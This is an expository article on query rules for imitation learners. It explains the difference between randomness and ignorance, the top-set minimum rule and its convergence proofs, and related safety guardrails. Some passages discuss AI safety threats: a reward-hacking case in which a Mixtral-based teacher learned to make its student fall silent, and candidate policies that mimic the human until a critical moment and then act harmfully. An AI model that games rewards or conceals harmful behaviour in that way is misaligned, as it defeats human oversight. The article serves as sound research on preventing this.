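# When an AI imitator should ask the human: ignorance versus randomness as the trigger

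## What an imitator that can ask must decide

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the *imitator*) learns to act by copying a person (the *demonstrator*). Often the imitator studies a set of recorded choices and then works alone. In other designs, at each step the imitator either picks an action itself or makes a *query*, which means it hands the choice to the demonstrator and learns from what they do. Queries protect against mistakes, but they take up the demonstrator's time. An imitator that queries at every step saves no work, so its designer needs a rule for when it should ask.

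An imitator can be unsure what to do for two unrelated reasons. It may not yet have learned how the demonstrator chooses, or it may have learned this completely and the demonstrator chooses at random. An answer from the demonstrator reduces ignorance but does not obviously reduce randomness, so an imitator that asks whenever it is unsure can go on asking forever. The choice of rule has become a practical matter now that language models carry out long sequences of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), opens with the question of when such a system should defer, re-plan, ask or stop.

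### A travel agent and her imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a demonstrator who looks after three fussy clients at an expensive travel agency. When a client needs a restaurant for the night, she sends her colleagues four yes-or-no answers: whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She goes by intuition, and because many clients like variety, the same client can get different answers on different nights. For each client, each question has a fixed probability of "yes" (1/3, 2/3 or 1), and a client who sees strong evidence that the recommendations follow other probabilities will quit.

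The *history* is everything that has happened so far, including who made each choice. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The demonstrator has a policy, but the imitator sees only the choices that come out of it. It therefore starts from a list of candidate policies, in this case 3¹² = 531,441 of them, one for every way of filling in the twelve probabilities. Each candidate has a *prior* weight, which is its probability before any answers arrive. After each answer the imitator multiplies a candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate gave to the answer, and then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior weight*:

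$$w(\pi \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{demonstrator chose}} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Here π is a candidate policy, *h* is the history, and *a*ₖ is the action at step *k*. The product includes only the demonstrator's own choices, because an action the imitator picked is not evidence about her.

Suppose the imitator is learning how a single client answers the vegetarian question, and it starts with equal prior weight on three candidates, which answer "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If she answers "yes" one night and "no" another, the candidate that always answers "yes" is ruled out. The other two each give that pair of answers a probability of 2/9, so each has a posterior probability of one half. Every further "yes" doubles the odds of the 2/3 candidate over the 1/3 candidate, and every further "no" halves them.

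At this point the imitator's uncertainty about her next answer has two parts. *Aleatoric uncertainty* would remain even if the imitator knew her policy exactly. For example, a probability of 2/3 still leaves tonight's answer uncertain. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which policy she follows, and further answers can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey, compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

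A low probability is a poor guide to whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or randomness. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, consider a language model writing about digit 5641 of π. The model may give any particular reply a small probability because it does not know the digit, or because there are many acceptable ways to word a reply. They point out that trust in the model should depend on how close its probabilities are to the true ones.

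### Two coins with the same forecast

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, and so of how hard its outcome is to predict, is *entropy*, which for probabilities *p*(*a*) is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

in bits. A certain outcome has zero entropy, a fair coin has one bit, and a coin that lands heads two times in three has about 0.92 bits.

Suppose the demonstrator can make a decision by tossing either of two coins. The imitator knows that the first is fair. It knows that the second has either two heads or two tails, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. For either coin, its forecast for the next toss is 50% heads, with an entropy of one bit. Now suppose each coin lands heads once.

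| | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads before the toss | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of that forecast | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy left if the imitator knew the coin exactly | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected information about the coin from one toss | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Forecast of heads after one head | 50% | 100% |

Seeing one flip removes all uncertainty about the trick coin's later flips but none about the fair coin's. The entropy of any forecast is likewise the sum of two parts, the average entropy that would remain under each candidate policy and the *mutual information*, which is the expected number of bits the next answer would reveal about the policy. Researchers commonly use the first part to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the second to measure epistemic uncertainty.

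Only a forecast of several tosses can distinguish the coins. The imitator should expect three heads in a row with probability 1/8 from the fair coin and 1/2 from the trick coin. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with two agents. One believes that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and the other believes that it always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). Both assign probability 1/3 to tails on the next toss, but for a run of τ tails the first assigns (1/3)^τ and the second still assigns 1/3.

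Most real cases fall between the two coins. In the vegetarian question, the imitator gives equal weight to two candidate probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. Its forecast is therefore 50%, which has an entropy of one bit, and 0.92 bits would remain even if it knew which candidate was right. The next answer would give it only about 0.08 bits of information about which one is. The imitator has no idea which of two opposite policies it faces, yet almost all of its uncertainty about tonight is aleatoric.

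### What the answer is for

An imitator may know how likely a human is to make each choice without knowing which one the human will make. Whether it should ask in that case depends on its goal, and there are at least three possible goals.

One aim, which Cohen and colleagues adopt, is to match the demonstrator's probabilities. Suppose the imitator has correctly settled on 2/3 for the vegetarian question. If it draws "yes" with probability 2/3, its draw is as good as hers, because whatever happens afterwards, including the client's decision to stay or quit, has the same probability whichever of them made the draw. Her answer wouldn't improve later choices either, because the imitator has nothing left to learn about the policy, so a query would take up her time for no benefit.

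Another aim is to take the action she would most probably take. A designer might want this for an assistant that should behave predictably. The imitator then has reason to ask only when the candidates disagree about which action is most likely. If two tied candidates give "yes" probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, it should ask, because they favour different answers. It needn't ask if the probabilities are 2/3 and 1, since both candidates favour "yes", although the difference would matter a good deal to an imitator that wanted to match her probabilities. A drawback of this aim is that always choosing the most likely action can misrepresent how often she would choose it. For example, a client might want a Michelin-starred restaurant two nights in three and get one every night. After twelve such recommendations, the hypothesis that this client's stars come with probability 1 fits the record about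 130 times better (1.5¹²) than the right policy does. In the travel example a client quits once that ratio passes 100, so the imitator would lose this client despite picking the most likely answer every time.

The remaining aim is to find out what this person wants now. The demonstrator may have already made up her mind about tonight. The imitator still assigns her answer a probability of 2/3, but a query can now reveal what she chose. Under this aim, asking a human who chooses at random is useful every time, even if the imitator knows her probabilities exactly. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, asking about each toss yields a full bit of information.

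In the chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Academies panel reviewing methods for estimating earthquake hazard used a coin flip to argue that the distinction between randomness and ignorance does not matter for decisions. Before the flip, the uncertainty is aleatory (due to randomness). After the flip, with the coin still covered, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic (due to ignorance), and a rational person should bet the same way in both cases. That is right for someone who can only bet, but someone who can also ask to see the coin can learn the outcome by asking only after the flip. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise argue that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide at once, but becomes relevant when the agent can decline, wait, or act to reduce its uncertainty.

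*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) uses decision theory to make this dependence on aims exact. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, given a loss function that states how bad each action is in each possible case. If the loss is squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, it is the entropy. Decision-makers with different losses should therefore not expect to share a measure of uncertainty. Under the logarithmic loss, an imitator trying to predict tonight's actual choice should count the whole entropy of its forecast. One trying to match the policy should count only the mutual information, which is the average extra loss from using its blended forecast instead of the true policy's.

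### Why an entropy rule never stops asking

Suppose the designer wants the imitator to match the demonstrator's probabilities but has it ask whenever its forecast has more than half a bit of entropy. When 1/3 and 2/3 are equally likely, the forecast has one bit, so the imitator asks. It is right to ask then, because the answer would reveal about 0.08 bits about her policy. Once "yes" leads "no" by seven answers, the odds for 2/3 are 128 to 1, and the next answer would reveal only about 0.003 bits. But the forecast's entropy has fallen only to 0.92 bits, and it will settle at 0.918 as evidence for 2/3 accumulates. The imitator will therefore keep asking for as long as the client keeps eating.

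Raising the threshold does not fix this. At 0.95 bits, the imitator would not ask the demonstrator about vegetarian food, but it would also not ask about a trick coin that it believed 70% likely to be two-headed. Its forecast for that coin has an entropy of only 0.88 bits, even though seeing one toss would remove all its uncertainty. No entropy threshold can separate the two cases, because entropy adds together the imitator's ignorance and the randomness of the outcome, which the designer needs to keep apart.

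In the travel agency example, requests arrive on three steps in eight, so a run of 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps contains roughly 12,300 of them. Under the half-bit rule, the imitator would refer practically every one to the demonstrator, provided each client has at least one question with a probability other than 1. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues built asks only when its leading candidate policies disagree about what the demonstrator would do. It averaged about 487 queries per run over 20 runs, some 4% of the requests, and no client quit. They also prove that its probability of asking goes to zero however random the demonstrator is, provided her true policy is among the candidates, a condition called *realizability*. The toy example satisfies this condition by construction, but it isn't guaranteed for a real human.

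Asking reduces an imitator's ignorance only when the answers bear on what it doesn't know. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the data do not. They all come from one situation, where the outcomes are plain coin flips. In a second situation, the outcome equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first situation reveals the bit, but a single observation from the second does. If the second situation makes up a small share η of the data, the number of observations needed to learn the bit grows in proportion to 1/η. An imitator that hands over the very choice it is unsure about avoids this problem, because the answer comes from the situation that caused the doubt. An imitator that gathers all its answers on ordinary days, and later meets a client unlike any before, has answers that don't reduce its ignorance about that client.

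### How firm is the line?

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, which *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) translates as the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Both ideas have a long history in the study of probability. Engineers who assess rare hazards routinely used them, and they became popular in machine learning after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017.

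The distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty was also in doubt before it became popular in machine learning. The earthquake panel compared a model in which tremors strike at random across a region with one in which an uncertain number of faults lie in uncertain places. Total uncertainty about future earthquakes is about the same in both, but far more of it counts as epistemic in the fault model. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts the view, associated with the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen make the label depend on the modeller, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes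 that even a dice roll becomes deterministic for anyone who has measured all the relevant physical quantities.

Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, collect definitions that contradict one another. One of their examples is in effect the trick coin. A learner that has narrowed the candidates to "always heads" and "always tails" has the most epistemic uncertainty possible if the term means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but almost none if it means how many remain. They regard both definitions as well grounded. For an imitator, though, the number of candidates seems to be the wrong trigger for asking, because the imitator would guess the first toss wrong half the time and a single answer would prevent every later error. Their other example, a chatbot, is harder to dismiss, because a follow-up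 question can turn what looked like irreducible vagueness in the user's request into something the chatbot can learn. They also report an experimental comparison in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace both terms. They argue that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined only for a given loss function, learning method and way of collecting data. Young proves a related result, that no classification can both equate epistemic uncertainty with mutual information and define it as the part that more training data removes. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data will remove and a part that only data from a different source will remove.

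The designer of a query rule partly decides where the line between ignorance and randomness falls, though the distinction is still useful. Once the candidate policies, the information in the history and the permitted queries are fixed, the mutual information has a definite value and the imitator can act on it. If any of them changes, the line can move. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two overlapping classes that separate cleanly when the learner receives one more feature. Likewise, if the travel agent alternates between vegetarian and other restaurants, her choices will look random to an imitator whose candidate policies ignore the previous night, but an imitator whose candidates include it can learn the pattern from a few answers. Anything that influences her but never reaches the imitator will also look random to it.

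## Asking when the leading models of the human disagree

Once the designer has fixed the list of candidate policies, the imitator can check for its own ignorance directly. It takes the candidates that still fit the demonstrator's answers and compares the probabilities they give to her next choice. Her answer can show which candidate is right if those probabilities differ, but not if they are all the same, however unpredictable she is. Cohen and colleagues built their imitator around this comparison.

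### The rule

At each step the imitator brings its posterior weights up to date, using only the choices that the demonstrator made herself. It then ranks the candidates from heaviest to lightest and keeps a *top set*, which contains the candidates with enough weight to be worth taking seriously. If π₁ is the heaviest candidate, π₂ the next heaviest and so on, the top set is

$$\Pi^{\alpha}_{h} = \Big\{\pi_n : w(\pi_n \mid h) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h)\Big\}$$

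where the cut-off α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. A candidate gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. (One sentence in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the definition and the proofs use the version above.) The heaviest candidate always gets in. The set never holds more than 1/α candidates, because the *n*th candidate has at most 1/*n* of the combined weight of the first *n*. A smaller α admits more candidates and makes the imitator more cautious.

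For each action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it:

$$m(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}_{h}} \pi(a \mid h)$$

It takes action *a* on its own with probability *m*(*a*). Unless the members agree exactly, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator spends the remainder on asking:

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a m(a)$$

This remainder θ is the *query probability*. When a query happens, the demonstrator makes the choice and the imitator learns from it.

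Because *m*(*a*) is the minimum over the top set, it cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking *a* if the true policy is in that set. The imitator is then never more likely to take an action unassisted than she is to take it, though it may be less likely to take some actions.

### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrator chooses among three actions, L, R and S, and the imitator has three candidate policies. Policy A has a weight of 0.60, B has 0.39 and C has 0.01.

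| Action | A | B | C | Minimum over A and B | Minimum over A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | | | | 0.1 | 0.9 |

C has a 1% chance of being right. With α = 0.05, it would need a weight of at least 0.05 to enter the top set, so the set contains only A and B. They nearly agree, and the imitator asks with probability 0.1. With α = 0.005, C's weight of 0.01 is enough to enter. C gives L zero probability, and A and B give S zero probability, so R is the only action to which all three give any probability. Including C therefore raises the probability of asking from 0.1 to 0.9. C would have the same effect if its weight were 0.3, because the minimum doesn't depend on how the weight is spread within the top set. A rule based on mutual information, the subject of the next section, does take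 the weights into account.

The extra questions from the smaller α soon stop, because a single answer decides whether C remains a leading model. If the demonstrator chooses L, C is impossible. If she chooses S, A and B are impossible and C is certain. If she chooses R, C's weight falls to about 0.002, which is below the cut-off.

Leaving C out of the top set leads the imitator to make mistakes if C is the true policy. With α = 0.05, the imitator would make an average of nine choices on its own before its first query, and about five would be L, which this demonstrator never picks. With α = 0.005, it would never pick L on its own while C was in the top set.

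Telling A from B takes much longer. If A is the true policy, each L multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.2, and each R multiplies them by 0.8. On average, each answer moves the odds towards A by only 0.03 bits, so B needs roughly 120 answers to drop out of the top set at α = 0.05. Since the imitator asks on one step in ten, that takes about 1,200 steps. The imitator then stops asking, although the demonstrator still chooses L or R with equal probability. Without new answers, its weights also stop changing. If an unlucky run of answers had removed the true policy and left one wrong candidate alone in the top set, the imitator could not correct the error.

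### Disagreement as a distance

When the top set has two members, the query probability is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The smaller of two numbers equals half of their sum minus half of their difference. Adding this up over all actions gives

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min\big(\pi_1(a), \pi_2(a)\big) = \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\pi_1(a) - \pi_2(a)\big|$$

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. For A and B it is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. For A and C it is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9.

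If both policies are the same distribution, the distance between them is zero, whether the demonstrator flips a fair coin or always does the same thing. When any number of leading models fully agree, the minimum probability of each action is the probability they all assign to it. These minimums sum to one, so the probability of asking is zero and the imitator makes its own random draw.

When the top set has three or more members, the query probability is at least as large as the greatest distance between any two of them, and it can be larger. Suppose one policy chooses between L and R with equal probability, another does the same with L and S, and a third with R and S. Any two of these policies are only 0.5 apart, but each action has zero probability under one of them, so every minimum is zero and the imitator is certain to ask. A large and varied top set can therefore cause many queries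 even when no two of its members differ greatly.

### The travel agency, step by step

In the travel agency simulation, Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴, so a candidate stayed in the top set until the odds against it reached about a hundred trillion to one. Even with this cautious setting, the imitator needed only 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run.

The paper also gives the imitator's state at step 1,000 of one run. For the second client, the demonstrator's true probabilities of "yes" to the four questions are 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1, so she gives the combined answer "no, yes, no, yes" with probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/9, or 0.222. The imitator gives this answer on its own with half that probability, 0.111, because a rival candidate in the top set puts the chance of "yes" to unfamiliar local specialities at 2/3 instead of 1/3.

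The printed weights imply that the imitator had by then seen 44 answers about this client, 33 with "no" to local specialities and 11 with "yes". That puts the odds against the rival at 2²², or about four million to one. Most statisticians would have rejected the rival long before, but it still counts at α = 10⁻¹⁴. When the same calculation is done for all sixteen possible combinations, the minimums add up to 10/27, so the imitator would refer a request from this client to the demonstrator about 63% of the time.

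The total number of queries also follows roughly from α. Where the true probability is 1/3 or 2/3, each answer doubles or halves the odds between those two values, and the odds in favor of the true value gain an average of one net doubling every three answers. Reaching odds of a hundred trillion to one takes 47 doublings, or about 141 answers. Three clients then need about 420 answers, and somewhat more because each client has four questions and the queries continue until the last one is settled. The observed total of 487 is close to this estimate.

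This simulation suits the rule well because each answer about a client is relevant to every later request from that client. Learning to imitate a human with less structured behaviour would take more answers.

### Why the questions fade although the human stays random

Cohen and colleagues prove three results that depend on one another. Write *w*\* for the prior weight of the true policy, |𝒜| for the number of actions and θₜ for the query probability at step *t*. The first result limits how much the imitator asks:

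$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w^*} + 12\Big)$$

An infinite sum of cubes can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the query probability must do so too.

On average, a candidate with the wrong probabilities loses weight relative to the true policy with each answer that it predicts differently. The proof uses this to bound the error of the weighted average of the *n* heaviest candidates. The squared errors of this average, summed over all the answers the imitator could ever see, have an expected total of at most 6/*w*\* + 3. Each member of the top set makes up at least a share α of such an average for some *n*, so the members must converge on the true probabilities as the averages do, and their minimums converge too. If the demonstrator tosses a fair coin, the minimums converge on one half and one half. The query probability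 counts only the probability that the candidates don't share, so her randomness does not add to it once they agree.

The cube appears because the imitator sees an answer only when it asks. The argument limits the sum of θ² over the steps with a query. A query happens with probability θ, so over all steps this becomes a limit on the sum of θ × θ², which is θ³.

A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. If θₜ fell as 1/√*t*, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the expected number of queries would be about 200 in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million. In general, the bound lets the expected number of queries in *T* steps grow as fast as *T*^(2/3), so the share of steps with a query falls to zero, though perhaps slowly. The constants are also enormous. With the travel agency's 17 possible actions, counting the one for no request, the right-hand side is about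 2 × 10⁵⁰, so even an imitator that asked at all 32,768 steps would satisfy the bound. The theorem guarantees that queries eventually become rare, but the count in the simulation is low because those particular candidates can quickly be told apart. The authors call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would improve it.

Few queries would be worth little if the imitator had settled on the wrong policy. The next result concerns the chance that the true policy π\* is in the top set at every step:

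$$P\big(\pi^* \in \Pi^{\alpha}_{h} \text{ at every step}\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w^*}$$

The proof uses the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight, whose expected value never rises. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because if the chance were higher, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting for the rise. With half a million equally weighted candidates and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of ever losing the true policy is below one in a hundred million.

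In the example with L, R and S, if C is the true policy and α = 0.005, the theorem guarantees only a 50% chance that C stays in the top set. The actual chance is 90%, since C drops out only if the first answer is R. At α = 0.05 the theorem guarantees nothing, because α exceeds C's prior weight. So α has to be well below the true policy's prior weight, which the designer can only estimate.

The remaining result says that the imitator converges on the demonstrator. Let *E* be the event that the true policy stays in the top set throughout. Then

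$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_a \big|m_t(a) - \pi^*(a)\big|\Big)^3 \,\Big|\, E\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w^* + 12)}{1 - \alpha/w^*}$$

This follows almost directly from the other two. As long as the true policy is in the top set, no action's minimum probability exceeds its true probability, so the total shortfall over all actions is exactly θ. The error therefore shrinks as queries become rarer.

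Including the queries, the imitator takes action *a* with probability *m*(*a*) + θπ\*(*a*), at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's own probability. If A is the true policy in the example and α = 0.05, action L happens with probability 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead of 0.5. An action she would never take also has probability zero under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to whole courses of events. If the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. Their bound weakens as the run gets longer. It also falls only with a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, so it is useful only for events that are extraordinarily rare under her.

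Earlier theory on imitation learning assumed that the situation restarts after each attempt. A driving system meets that assumption only if it gets a new car after every crash. These results hold without restarts and in any kind of environment.

### If the true policy is not on the list

All three theorems assume realizability. Without it, the leading candidates can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the list contains only A and B, and the demonstrator chooses L with probability 0.3 and R with probability 0.7. Her answers favour A, the closer of the two, and B eventually drops out. The imitator then stops asking and picks L half the time. Bengio and colleagues describe the same outcome for independent observations, where the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. If she ever chose S, to which both candidates assign probability zero, Bayes' rule would give no posterior,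 and the designer would need a separate instruction for that case.

Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption can't be met in many settings, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that the imitator will probably avoid a bad event if the best approximation on its list does, but don't prove it.

A designer can make the assumption more plausible by lengthening the list. In theory, the list could contain every computer program that computes a policy, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. But this would make *w*\* tiny. A policy that takes a trillion bits to write down would have a prior weight of about 2 to the power of minus a trillion, and α would have to be even smaller.

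Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, argued about how much this matters. A simplified version of one objection supposes *N* equally weighted candidates, where each wrong candidate differs from the true one on a single decision, and no two differ on the same decision. Every answer eliminates only one candidate, so the imitator has to ask almost *N* times, and the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/*w*\*. One of the paper's authors agreed, and added that the bound he had proved was worse than that. But he thought the case was unrealistic, because most wrong candidates would fail on the first few observations and the true policy would gain weight exponentially. The paper similarly suggests letting the demonstrator make the first choices and treating the posterior after them as the new prior.

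The commenters worried mainly about candidates that predict the demonstrator perfectly until some important moment and then predict a harmful action. The demonstrator's answers before that moment can't rule them out. One commenter sketched a rule for the simple case of two actions and a human who never acts at random. The commenter assumed that the harmful candidates have a combined prior weight of at most ε and that the true policy has a prior weight of at least δ. The imitator discards every candidate with a weight below δ, then adds up the prior weights of the remaining candidates that predict each action. It acts if one action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε or if all the remaining candidates predict the same action. Otherwise it asks.

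While the surviving weight is large compared with ε, the imitator queries the human only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer removes about half of the weight and this stage takes about log(1/ε) queries. Each later query removes at least one candidate with a weight of δ or more, which allows roughly ε/δ further queries. The total is far lower than 1/*w*\* if harmful candidates are rare, but nobody in the discussion could show that they are. One participant thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Another replied that a harmful candidate must contain what it needs to predict the human correctly, so the honest version should be simpler, but they didn't settle the question.

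Some restriction on what the human might do seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor and must avoid irreparable mistakes. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost sure to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, the paper's algorithm avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while its rate of asking goes to zero.

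In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent instead asks when the current situation is far from those it has already asked about, and otherwise follows its usual algorithm. It asks in a new situation even if every plausible policy agrees on the action, whereas the top-set rule would act without asking. This gives some protection when the list of models omits the true one. But the designer must supply a measure of distance, which is only useful if nearby situations call for similar actions. The mentor in that paper also reports a definite action for each situation, so the agent never has to distinguish the mentor's randomness from its own ignorance.

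### Later uses of the top set

Bengio and colleagues use the same top set to decide whether an action is safe. Each candidate is a theory about the world instead of a policy, and gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. They take the highest of these probabilities over the top set. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this maximum is at least the true probability of harm at every step. A guardrail can therefore block any action whose maximum exceeds a fixed limit. The guardrail relies on the most cautious estimate in the set, as the imitator does when it uses the lowest probability that the human would take an action.

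One test of the guardrail used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm pays a random amount whose average depends on one of 1,024 equally likely hidden patterns. The machine explodes if a payment is too high. An agent that preferred high payments played 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each.

With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the weighted average of all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. To guarantee 95% reliability here, α would have to be below about 0.00005, at the cautious end of the range.

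For larger values of α in the experiment, the maximum was, on average, at or above the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But this average was misleading, because the guardrail overestimated mainly on the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true probability of 0.5, the maximum was usually too low.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, apply the top set to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. Developers who train language models this way usually penalise the system for departing from a *base policy*, a model trained only to predict. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, which for a new policy π and a base policy β is

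$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The penalty is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits, and is infinite if π takes an action to which β gives zero probability. The authors argue that this penalty is unreliable when the base policy is a weighted average of everything a human might plausibly do. Such an average must give some probability to actions the human would never take, and a system seeking reward can exploit that.

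In the A, B and C example, suppose A is the true policy, so the human never picks S, but S earns a high reward. The weighted average gives S a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the first S uses about 4.7 nats. In this set-up the base policy treats the system's own actions as if the human had taken them, so after the first S it puts all its weight on C and gives S a probability of 0.9. Each further S uses only about 0.1 nats. With a budget of 10 nats, the system can pick S 51 times in a row.

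An experiment with a real language model produced a similar pattern. A system based on Mixtral, an openly available language model, was trained to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The system learned to say nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral, which earns half of the maximum reward. It used most of its budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent used little more. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the original model's conversations better about 89% of the time when the budget was 20 nats and 85% when it was 10.

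Their proposed remedy is to use the top-set minimum *m*(*a*) as the base policy. As long as the true policy is in the top set, *m*(*a*) is at most the human's own probability, so the penalty is at least as large as the penalty for departing from the human. In the example, *m*(S) is zero at either value of α, so a single S exceeds any budget. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no policy will fit within the budget, so the system must be free to decline to act and, ideally, to ask a human. The experiment demonstrated the problem but didn't test the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute the top set for a large model. Bengio and colleagues also say that approximating it is much harder than approximating the posterior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think that several separately trained models might serve as a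 substitute for the top set. Where catastrophe is possible, however, they would want a strong argument that those models cover every important possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm for sampling from several existing models, some of which may be unsafe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models were to produce it. It abstains after a set number of rejections. In the strictest setting, with one draw and only one model assumed safe, the acceptance probability is the lowest probability any model gives the output, divided by the models' average probability for it. The algorithm therefore produces each output with exactly that lowest probability, as the imitator does with the models in its top set, and abstains where the imitator would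 ask. It doesn't need to list all the possible outputs, which would be impossible for long texts.

More rounds make the algorithm abstain less often but weaken its guarantee. With A and B as the models, it abstains 10% of the time with one round and 1% with two, but the probability of L rises from 0.5 to 0.55, which is more than A gives it. In general, *R* rounds can multiply the risk by as much as *R*. The guarantee requires some of the models to be safe but none to match a human exactly, so it avoids the realizability assumption. In the strictest setting, however, one bad model can force the algorithm to abstain, much as C forced the imitator to ask. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and an imitator that relied on such models would ask most of the time.

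## Asking in proportion to what the answer would teach

The minimum rule ignores how much weight each candidate in the top set has. An imitator could instead ask in proportion to the mutual information, the number of bits it expects the next answer to reveal.

### Splitting the entropy of a forecast

Let *w*(π) be the posterior weight of candidate π, and π(*a*) the probability it gives to action *a*. The imitator's forecast is the weighted average p̄(*a*) = Σ *w*(π)π(*a*). For any candidate and any action that it allows,

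$$-\log_2 \bar p(a) = -\log_2 \pi(a) + \log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

because the two logarithms of π(*a*) cancel. Now multiply both sides by *w*(π)π(*a*), the probability that π is the right policy and that the demonstrator then chooses *a*, and add up over all candidates and actions. The left-hand side becomes the entropy of the forecast, and the right-hand side becomes two sums:

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \sum_\pi w(\pi)\,H(\pi) \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\pi w(\pi)\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\bar p(a)}}_{I}$$

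The first sum is the average entropy of the candidates. The other, *I*, is the mutual information, also called the *expected information gain*.

Bayes' rule explains the second name. If the demonstrator answers *a*, the weight of π changes from *w*(π) to *w*(π | *a*) = *w*(π)π(*a*)/p̄(*a*). The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore the factor by which the answer multiplies the candidate's weight, and substituting it gives

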